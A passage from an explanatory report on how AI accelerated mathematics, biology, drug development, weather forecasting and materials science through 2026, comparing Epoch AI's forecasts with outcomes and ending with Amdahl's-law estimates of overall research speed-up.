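The effect on students may be more serious. FrontierMath's questions are meant to resemble those that mathematicians face early in their careers, so AI can probably solve many of the problems that supervisors now give to doctoral students. A student who gets the answer from a model may not learn the methods. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis and tried to learn every tool that might help, which is probably why he could recognise the right analogy. Future mathematicians will need another way to develop that kind of judgement if AI solves their early problems for them.

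Many people were suspicious because Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" but denied any commercial motive, and outsiders have checked the proof, so his motive is irrelevant to whether it is correct. Still, he used a model that mathematicians elsewhere could not, and they will be at a disadvantage as long as companies withhold their best models.

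### Why the forecasts were too low

People who relied on judgement mostly did worse than Epoch AI:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025: models solve FrontierMath as early as 2027 | Tier 4 was saturated in September 2026 |
| Sevilla, 2025: AI does most of the work on one famous problem by 2030 | AI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |
| Tao, 2026: an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | It came in November 2026 |
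| Superforecasters, 2026: 10% chance that another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year | The Riemann hypothesis fell in November |

One event to which forecasters gave a 10% chance is weak evidence against them. Taken together, though, these forecasts were clearly too cautious.

Epoch AI's predicted date for AI solving FrontierMath was only a few months late. Its larger mistake was to underestimate what a model that solved FrontierMath could do. Mathematicians expected a good assistant, and no benchmark measured proving new theorems, so the S-curve method had no scores to extrapolate. Epoch AI also worried about a shortage of training data, because mathematicians publish their finished proofs but rarely their failed attempts. Reinforcement learning on checked proofs gets around that shortage.

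The same mistake is likely wherever a program can check the whole goal with little computation, including in the design of algorithms and of software that has an exact specification. Mowshowitz quotes a broader claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety advocate, that the methods should work for anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. Williams thinks it is also possible that the skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

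The evidence so far fits a view between these two. Progress in mathematics is a reason to expect faster AI research, as Patel argues. But a Lean proof is the finished result a mathematician wanted, while a benchmark score is only a sign that a model will be useful. In experimental fields, researchers must still confirm even a perfect prediction by measurement, so forecasts based on benchmark trends are less likely to greatly underestimate progress.

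### From theorems to applications

Epoch AI expected new mathematics to take years to reach applied research, and the results of 2026 show why. Banks and web browsers use prime numbers with hundreds of digits for encryption. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds, a computer can prove that a number is prime with a limited number of tests. Alpöge's code proves the form of the hypothesis that Miller's method requires. For a 300-digit number, though, the best general limit is about 950,000 tests. Programs already use about 20 random tests, and a number that is not prime has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing them all, so there is no reason to switch to Miller's method.

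The theorem that Cook discusses is even further from practical use. Suppose a program must determine whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was, roughly, the conjecture that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Researchers had assumed it in hundreds of papers to show that other problems were hard. OpenAI's model proved it false by finding a faster method.

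Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method tries every choice on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it would not help below that size. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Researchers may eventually turn the idea into a practical algorithm, but they would have to improve it enormously.

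AI's ability to write proofs will probably be useful sooner than the theorems it proves, because proofs can also be used to verify software. A proof can show that a program will never break a given rule, whatever its input, which testing can't do. Amazon already uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access which data. Few companies could afford such proofs when experts had to write them, but AI can now write them much more cheaply. People would still have to check that the rule matches what they intend.

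## Biology and drug development

A biologist who gets a prediction about a molecule from AI still has to make the molecule and measure what it does. If it is meant to be a drug, testing whether it helps patients then takes years. Epoch AI therefore expected that by 2030 AI would speed up early drug research considerably but have little effect on which medicines people can get.

Biologists use two kinds of AI. Specialised models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, learn from measurements of molecules to predict specific things, such as a protein's shape. General assistants, such as Claude, read papers, plan experiments and analyse results. In a 2025 forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI found stronger evidence for the specialised models. Its main example was DeepMind's own AlphaFold, but few biologists would object to that choice, since AlphaFold's lead developers had shared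 the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### Predicting shapes and interactions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it can do. AlphaFold's input is the order of the amino acids, along with the sequences of related proteins from other species. Two positions that tend to change together from species to species probably touch in the folded protein, so these comparisons contain clues about the shape. The output is a position for each atom and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is. Other tasks need different inputs:

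| Task | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | One amino acid sequence | The folded shape |
| Small-molecule docking | A protein and a chemical formula | Where and how the molecule attaches |
| Protein–protein interaction | Two amino acid sequences | Whether the proteins attach, and their joint shape |
| Binder design | The shape of a target protein | The sequence of a new protein that should attach to it |

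Docking means predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein, which matters because most drugs work by attaching this way. On the PoseBusters benchmark, a prediction is correct if it is within 0.2 nanometres of the molecule's measured position, about the width of an atom. AlphaFold 3 got about three quarters of the cases right in 2024 without being told where on the protein to look. Epoch AI expected models to solve this benchmark within a few years. It expected predicting interactions between arbitrary proteins to take longer, but thought models might do it fairly well by 2030.

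Protein interactions are hard to predict partly because so few pairs of proteins interact. Humans have about 20,000 kinds of protein, which make 200 million possible pairs. Suppose 200,000 pairs interact, and a model detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will predict 180,000 real interactions and about 2 million false ones, so more than 90% of the interactions it predicts will be false.

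### The data behind AlphaFold

AlphaFold's developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 with seven structures. Biologists worked out each structure by experiment, and journals came to require them to deposit their results. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures in a standard format. Repeating those experiments would cost $17 billion, based on a common estimate of $100,000 per structure. Since 1994, a contest called CASP had also tested prediction methods every two years on structures that were not yet public, so developers could tell whether a new method worked.

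Most properties that determine whether a drug works have no such archive. Laboratories have measured how tightly many molecules bind, but under different conditions, so the results are hard to combine. Companies often keep data on toxic molecules private. Data on whether a drug helps patients is the scarcest, because collecting it takes a clinical trial, and American regulators approve only about 50 new drugs a year. According to a National Academies report quoted by Epoch AI, reliable, well-curated data is scarce across the life sciences, with genetic sequences and molecular structures the main exceptions.

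Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. The company Leash Bio, for instance, measures in bulk which small molecules bind to which proteins, but nobody can test in bulk whether drugs cure a disease.

### Unfamiliar targets

Models do worse on molecules unlike those in their training data. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on recently published structures of proteins with small molecules attached. Accuracy fell steeply as the structures became less similar to the training data. In another 2025 study, Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the pocket where a protein normally holds the molecule ATP, so that ATP should no longer attach there. The models still mostly placed it there. They apparently relied more on resemblance to known examples than on the forces between atoms.

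An average score can hide this weakness. If 80% of a benchmark's cases resemble the training data, and a model gets 90% of those right but only 30% of the others, it will score 78%. A company working on a disease with no existing drugs will mostly face unfamiliar cases, so it should expect accuracy closer to 30%. Epoch AI reports that predictions of which small molecules would bind were barely better than chance on a 2024 test by Leash Bio.

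Models have also become better at predicting binding strength. Boltz-2, a 2025 model from MIT and the company Recursion, came close to the accuracy of detailed physical simulations on standard tests, with about a thousandth of the computing. But it was trained on the same scattered measurements as other models, so it probably has similar trouble with unfamiliar proteins.

### Designing binders

To design a binder, researchers usually start with a model that proposes a shape to fit the target. Another model finds an amino acid sequence that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor then checks the result, and the researchers make the best candidates in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that this work took months before such models, and that computational experts still needed days or weeks to operate them.

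Claude can now do much of this work. It designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded on 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Between 22% and 35% of its designs attached to their target, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins. On one target, RBX1, 40% of Claude's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of those in an earlier competition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*.

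A higher success rate saves a lot of laboratory work. If each design succeeds independently, a success rate of 3.7% gives ten designs a 31% chance of including at least one binder. At 22%, the chance is 92%, so a research group could order ten proteins instead of screening hundreds. But to work as a drug, a binder also has to reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body and avoid binding to other proteins.

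### General assistants in the laboratory

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find the problem in a laboratory procedure. A question might describe an experiment that produced too little DNA and ask which step to change. Epoch AI expected models to solve the open-ended version, which has no answer choices, before 2030. Scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience had a median score of 42% when OpenAI gave them this version. On a similar test about virology, OpenAI's o3 scored 44% in 2025, twice the average of expert virologists who answered questions in their own specialities.

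AI models that answer biology questions well do not necessarily make people better at laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks such as growing cells. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. Beginners often fail because of poor technique, which text can't easily fix, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI helps experienced biologists or how useful the models of late 2026 are.

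Assistants also lack knowledge that experts rarely write down. When a Stanford group used Biomni, its Claude-based biology agent, to help diagnose rare diseases, Claude approached the cases very differently from a clinician. Anthropic reports that the agent performed well after the group interviewed an expert and gave it the expert's method step by step. Many biological databases are also hard for agents to use because they are designed for people to click through web pages. According to Anthropic, agents were unreliable even at retrieving virus sequences until they had a dedicated tool for it.

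Laboratories have confirmed some ideas from AI. In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, suggested three types of drug for liver scarring. Two reduced scarring in human liver tissue grown in a laboratory, while two drugs chosen by a researcher had little effect. The system also proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. It matched an unpublished finding by José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, although the team's earlier papers contained part of the answer.

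Robots can also run the experiments. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and robots tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds. The companies reported in early 2026 that this had cut the cost of making one protein by 40%. The task suits AI because each test is quick and gives a clear number. Automation would not shorten an experiment that has to follow mice for six months.

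In June 2026 Anthropic's Zubair Jandali said that Claude could now "run the work" of life science research instead of just helping with it, according to R&D World. People still do all the physical work in Anthropic's own biology laboratory.

### The September enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. They asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

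In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that the search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents found about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

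An agent made the discovery during a side investigation, when it found a repeating pattern in the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. According to Constantin, the agent counted the copies and looked for similar systems, including in published papers, before writing up the finding. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, has the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of the repeat. Its layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

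Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what ART does for the virus or whether it could edit genes. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), one biologist objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and Eli Lilly's chief executive agreed. The history of CRISPR supports this view. Researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, showed in 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses, and turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012.

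Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this, but it had shared unpublished work with Claude while writing code and drafting papers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) recounts Mestre's interview with The New York Times, in which he worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of ART.

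Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and says he cannot demonstrate it. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Anthropic's technical report partly supports this. The first search ran without people, but people directed the later analysis, and four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

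Two groups can easily find the same pattern independently. If that happened here, agents took less than a day to identify something specialists had thought worth years of study, which would be impressive even though Mestre's team found it first. It would be much less impressive if Claude had learned about the repeats from the team's conversations. No public evidence shows that it did, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to rule it out.

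### From target to approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that is overactive in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that affects the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. These steps take about five years for a well-understood target. Phase I trials then test the drug's safety in a few dozen people, and phase II trials test whether it seems to work in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

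Trials and approval typically take eight years, and about half of drug candidates fail in each of the three trial phases, according to studies that Epoch AI cites. At that rate, about one in eight gets through all three. Estimates of the cost per approved drug, including failures, range from about $1 billion (Olivier Wouters and colleagues, 2020) to $2.6 billion (Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, 2016). Trials account for about half of the industry's research spending.

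One study that Epoch AI cites found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new drug target and the first clinical trial. AI could save far more time in this stage than in the trials, but most of the benefits would arrive long after 2030.

### Which drugs could arrive by 2030

Epoch AI argued that the drugs approved in 2030 would probably be ones already in trials in 2025. The psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which Nimbus Therapeutics developed with the software company Schrödinger, is a good test case. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* calls its design AI-driven, although Schrödinger's software also relies heavily on physical simulation. The Japanese company Takeda bought the drug in December 2022 for $4 billion in guaranteed cash, according to BioPharma Dive.

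In phase III trials, more than half of the patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and about 30% had completely clear skin (AJMC, 2025). The pill also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). But Icotyde, a newly approved pill with a different target, had similar results in its own trials, according to figures in Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*. Computer-aided design seems to have produced a very good but conventional drug.

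The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Approval would fit Epoch AI's claim about the pipeline, since the drug was in late trials by 2025, but it would count against the forecast's statement that AI's contributions were unlikely to lead to approved products by 2030. However, Epoch AI was mainly thinking of newer AI, and acknowledged that AI-enabled drugs arguably existed already under a broader definition.

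AI played a larger role in developing Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, helping to choose both the target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 people with a lung-scarring disease, published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could easily give a different result. Recursion dropped an AI-discovered drug for a brain blood vessel disease in 2025, after early signs of benefit did not last.

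Researchers who began designing a drug in 2026 would have to develop it extremely fast to get it to patients by the end of 2030. Insilico took about 30 months to go from choosing a target to the first trial of rentosertib. At that speed, a project that started in January 2026 would begin trials in mid-2028, leaving two and a half years for the remaining steps, which usually take eight years.

Recent FDA changes do not close that gap. In 2025 the agency introduced vouchers that aim to cut its review of selected drugs from about a year to one or two months. In February 2026 its leaders said they would normally require one large trial instead of two. That saves a lot of money but often little time, because companies tend to run the two trials in parallel.

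The FDA has also outlined a faster path for treatments made for very few patients, such as the gene-editing therapy that doctors designed for a single baby in about six months in 2025. Treatments like this, and vaccines in an emergency, are the most likely exceptions to Epoch AI's claim, but they would not help most people with common diseases such as diabetes or dementia.

### Faster discovery or fewer failures

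AI could help by shortening discovery or by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. To compare the two, suppose discovery takes five years, the three phases take 1.5, 2.5 and 3 years, and the review takes one. Suppose also that every project produces a candidate for trials, that failed candidates stop at the end of a phase, and that the regulator approves all the rest. The last column counts the years of work on failed projects as well as successful ones:

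| Change | Start of discovery to approval | Project-years per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| None (50% succeed in each phase) | 13 years | 69 |
| Discovery takes half as long | 10.5 years | 49 |
| 70% succeed in each phase | 13 years | 29 |
| Both | 10.5 years | 22 |

Halving discovery time would bring each successful drug to patients 2.5 years sooner, a saving of 19%. For a new target, halving the 28 years of earlier research would save 14 years out of 36, or 39%. A higher success rate would let the same number of research teams produce more than twice as many drugs, though no single drug would arrive sooner. Raising the success rate in each phase from 50% to 57% would increase the number of approved drugs as much as halving discovery time.

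Early evidence on the success rates of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials is mixed. In a 2024 study, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 that had completed phase I succeeded, well above the usual rate. Only four of ten succeeded in phase II. With so few drugs, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 70%.

This pattern makes sense if AI has mostly improved the molecules. A better molecule is less likely to be toxic, which helps in phase I. But most drugs fail in phase II, often because blocking the target doesn't help patients even when the molecule blocks it perfectly. To predict that, a model would have to capture far more about how diseases work in people, and there is no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank to train it on.

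## Weather forecasting and new materials

Most of the AI used in weather forecasting and in the search for new materials is also specialised. Forecasters can check a prediction within days, but chemists who predict a new crystal have to make it first, which may take months or turn out to be impossible.

### How weather forecasting works

Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, divides traditional forecasting into three stages: observation, data assimilation and a physics-based forecast. Observations come from satellites, weather stations, balloons and ships, and they leave large gaps. In data assimilation, a computer starts from its own earlier forecast for the same moment and corrects it wherever there are measurements. For a single temperature, the simplest version is:

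best estimate = forecast + (measurement − forecast) × f² ÷ (f² + m²)

Here f and m are the typical errors of the forecast and the measurement. If the forecast is 14°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer shows 16°C with a typical error of 1°C, the best estimate is 15.6°C. Real systems correct millions of values together. The result, called an analysis, describes the whole atmosphere on a regular grid.

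A supercomputer then uses the equations for how air moves, heats up and carries water to calculate the weather a few minutes later. It repeats this 2,160 times for a 15-day forecast with ten-minute steps. Small errors at the start grow quickly, so weather services run an ensemble of dozens of forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict rain, the chance of rain is about 20%.

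A learned model usually replaces only the simulation. Developers train it on reanalysis, a record of past weather made by combining decades of observations with numerical models. In a typical design, the model takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. A 15-day forecast requires 60 such steps, and each prediction becomes part of the input to the next step.

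The AI model's training data and starting point both come from software that solves the equations of physics, though the model itself never does. If the reanalysis it is trained on is always too warm over a mountain range, the model will learn the same error. Epoch AI therefore regards AI more as an addition to numerical models than as a replacement.

Many ensemble models learn by minimising a score that compares all their forecasts with what happened:

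score = average distance from forecasts to outcome − ½ × average distance between forecasts

If the temperature turns out to be 20°C, a pair of forecasts of 18°C and 22°C scores 1 (counting each forecast's zero distance from itself), while a pair that both say 22°C scores 2, which is worse. The model therefore learns to spread its forecasts when it is likely to be wrong.

### Accuracy and cost

Google DeepMind trained its 2024 weather model, GenCast, for five days on 32 chips. One chip could then make a forecast in eight minutes, while leading numerical models need hours on a supercomputer. Epoch AI reports that AI methods can beat numerical ones by 10% to 30% on variables such as temperature, wind and rain.

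Weather services now use such models daily. In July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts alongside its physics model. The AI ensemble was up to 20% better than the physics model on some measures, including surface temperature, according to ECMWF (2025). A new version in May 2026 added waves and snow cover, and ECMWF (2026) reports that its single forecasts of both beat the physics model's.

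NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, introduced three AI forecasting systems in December 2025. It made the basic one by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). A 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing that the physics model needs, according to TechSpot.

NOAA's AI ensemble has 31 forecasts and needs 9% as much computing as the physics ensemble. Its forecasts stay useful for 18 to 24 hours longer. But a hybrid that pools both ensembles consistently beats either alone, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The two kinds of model probably make different errors, which partly cancel out.

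The savings look only slightly smaller when training is included. Training GenCast took as much chip time as running 28,800 forecasts, the number a service would produce in about five months if it ran 50 forecasts four times a day.

Google's newest model, WeatherNext 3, came out in September 2026 and supplies forecasts to Google Search and Maps. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model is about 5% more accurate than its predecessor for the upper atmosphere, equivalent to about six hours of extra warning. Google made that gain in little more than a year, while at the earlier rate of about a day per decade it would have taken two and a half years. Over six weeks of summer 2026, the model also beat ECMWF's AI ensemble by about 10% in the first week of the forecast.

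The improvement in rain forecasts depends on which rainfall data Google checked them against. WeatherNext 3 cut the error by up to 60% when checked against a satellite-based estimate, but by up to 30% against American radar and only 10% against rain gauges. The model had trained on the satellite estimate, so the two smaller figures are fairer.

### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

Hurricanes are a good public test of forecasting because forecasters publish their predictions before the storm arrives and anyone can check them afterwards. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

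The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead. The official forecast beat nearly every other model. Forecasters could use DeepMind's predictions when they made their own, so the results don't compare AI with people working without it. TechSpot reported a preliminary comparison in which DeepMind's average five-day error was 165 nautical miles, against 360 for the main American physics model.

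DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September the five-day track forecasts from DeepMind's model were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones. In October the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

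AI has helped less with a storm's strength. In 2026 DeepMind was about level with the official forecast, and an older method that combines several models and corrects their known biases did better. Human forecasters also remained better than the models at predicting rapid strengthening in 2025. Forecasters measure skill against a simple baseline drawn from past storms:

skill = (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

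In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted storm strength less accurately than the baseline. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut the error by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 storms, but ECMWF has not yet applied it to the ensemble. DeepMind's model had trained on records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on reanalysis. This probably explains much of the difference between the two models, because reanalysis blurs the small, violent core of a hurricane.

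People also need forecasts to be steady. DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but the early ones jumped around between runs. The National Hurricane Center deliberately gives up a little accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials cannot reverse an evacuation every six hours.

### Rare events and missing observations

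AI weather models have few examples of the most dangerous weather to learn from. Rasp and colleagues tested rain forecasts only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, which is ordinary rain, because heavier falls were too rare to score reliably. Larger ensembles (sets of forecasts for the same weather) help forecasters see unlikely outcomes. If a storm has a 2% chance of strengthening suddenly, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 forecasts will show it, but about 20 out of 1,000 will. DeepMind now runs 1,000 forecasts for each storm, and each forecast takes less than a minute of chip time.

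Those 20 forecasts are only useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts are better calibrated than those of earlier global models, which were overconfident. Its forecasts of cyclone strength and size, however, resemble one another too closely, more so than its predecessor's. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger model overfitted by learning the storm records too exactly.

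Developers also want to use observations directly. The latest analysis is 6 to 12 hours old by the time a forecaster can use it. WeatherNext 3 still starts from an analysis, but it adds satellite images that are about an hour old and makes a new forecast every hour, which gains two to three hours for rain. ECMWF is developing a system that forecasts from observations alone, but most global models of this kind either are not yet in routine use or have a coarser grid than numerical models.

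AI forecasting systems need measurements from all over the world, but most weather stations are in rich countries. WeatherNext 3 at first made large errors over the Andes and the Himalayas. Its developers fixed this by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour, with values from numerical models. Epoch AI names other obstacles, such as instruments whose readings arrive only every few weeks, and the money and permissions needed to install more. Google has published the satellite and radar data behind its model, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3*. This should help smaller research groups.

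### Weather in 2030 and the role of compute

Epoch AI expects forecasts in 2030 to be more accurate, better calibrated and more frequent, and expects much more research on collecting and using observations. Hourly forecasts arrived in 2026, so this prediction looks safe. How well people will use the forecasts is less certain, though the potential value is high. Epoch AI cites an estimate that better hurricane forecasts saved the United States $70 billion between 2007 and 2020.

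The growth in training compute for general models hardly matters for weather forecasting. Even if GenCast's 32 chips had been as fast as H100s, its training would have taken about 5.5×10^21 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, roughly 1/90,000 of Grok 4's total. The AI ensemble that ECMWF introduced in 2025 has 229 million parameters, while a typical leading language model of that year had nearly a trillion.

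Larger models improve weather forecasts. The main part of WeatherNext 3 has about 2.4 times as many parameters as that of its predecessor, judging by its width and number of layers. But the record of past weather grows by only one year each year, and a bigger model can overfit it. A general model trained with 10^29 FLOP would probably help most by writing software that turns new kinds of measurements into training data.

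### From a predicted crystal to a useful material

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips need crystals with particular properties. A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in every direction, and there are far too many possible patterns to try in a laboratory. A model can quickly estimate the energy of each one and pick out those that should be stable.

A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other compounds. Suppose a compound AB has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom, relative to the pure elements. For a new compound A₂B to be stable, its energy must be lower than that of a mixture of AB and leftover A, which averages −0.67 eV per atom. At −0.60 eV, A₂B would tend to break down into the mixture. At −0.70 eV, it is stable by 0.03 eV, which is about the typical error of the quantum calculations researchers use to check such predictions.

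A chemist then has to find ingredients and a temperature at which A₂B forms before something else does. X-rays can identify the product, and further tests show whether it conducts, stores energy or has some other desired property. A commercial material must also be cheap, safe and durable, and getting that far often takes more than a decade.

### How many of the new materials were new

In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME project reported in *Nature* that it had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. About 381,000 of them remained stable when researchers compared them with one another as well as with known compounds. That is eight times as many stable crystals as were known before. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals.

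The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's predicted compounds in 2024 and found little evidence of any that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that are impractical for products such as batteries. DeepMind stood by its results. Both sides may be right, since GNoME predicted stability and the critics were assessing usefulness.

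A second dispute concerned a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues rechecked the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new compounds. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which two elements are randomly distributed over the same positions. The predictions had put each element in its own position, which made the compounds look new. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

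The same problem came up in 2025 with Microsoft's MatterGen, which designs crystals with requested properties. Researchers asked it for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, made one of the materials it suggested and measured 169, a good result for a first attempt. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

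Other results from 2025 are more convincing. An MIT-led group used a tool called SCIGEN to generate 10 million crystals with unusual geometric patterns that might produce exotic magnetism. About a million passed a stability check. The researchers simulated 26,000 of these in detail and made two previously unreported compounds. Another MIT system, CRESt, combined AI with robots to test more than 900 mixtures for fuel cells in three months. The best catalyst delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. CRESt could learn from 3,500 electrical tests along the way, so fast measurement contributed as much to its success as prediction did.

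Epoch AI makes no forecast for materials and mentions them only as a speculative way to cut emissions. Computing matters somewhat more for materials than for weather, because quantum calculations can produce training data. Open Molecules 2025, a dataset from Meta and its partners, took six billion processor-hours to produce. But those calculations contain errors, and chemists cannot use them to determine which recipe will work.

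### The study that MIT disavowed

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, seemed to provide the missing evidence that AI made materials scientists more productive. It described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised the paper.

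In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The results had been precise and close to what many people already expected. Outsiders could not check them because the company was anonymous and the data were private. The figures that AI companies publish about their own research warrant similar caution, even when nobody suspects fraud.

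### The speed of checking

Some companies are trying to test materials faster. Periodic Labs, whose founders include a leader of GNoME, raised $300 million in 2025 to build laboratories where robots make and measure the materials that models propose. The laboratories could also record failed attempts, which chemists rarely publish. Models need data on these failures to learn which materials cannot be made.

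Automated materials labs still produce far fewer measurements than weather stations do. In 2024, about 20,000 of the weather stations that Google used reported roughly every hour, which gave its developers up to 480,000 temperature readings a day to compare with their forecasts. A-Lab tried fewer than four compounds a day. At that pace, testing GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals would take about 300 years. More computing would make the list of candidates longer, but chemists would still need many more and much faster measurements to find the useful materials.

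## How much faster science as a whole could go

Most research projects have a step that AI cannot speed up much, such as making and testing a new material, and that step limits how fast the whole project can go.

### The bottleneck formula

The formula for a scientist who programs part of the time also works for a whole project. If AI makes a share s of the project's time k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the project goes faster by this factor:

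1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a whole project can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a ten-month project consists of four months of desk research followed by six months of experiments. If AI makes the desk research ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 months, a speed-up of 1.56 times. Even if the desk research took no time, the experiments would still take six months, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1.67 times.

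| Share of time that AI speeds up | That share goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25x | 1.56x | 1.67x |
| 80% | 1.67x | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 1.9x | 6.9x | 20x |

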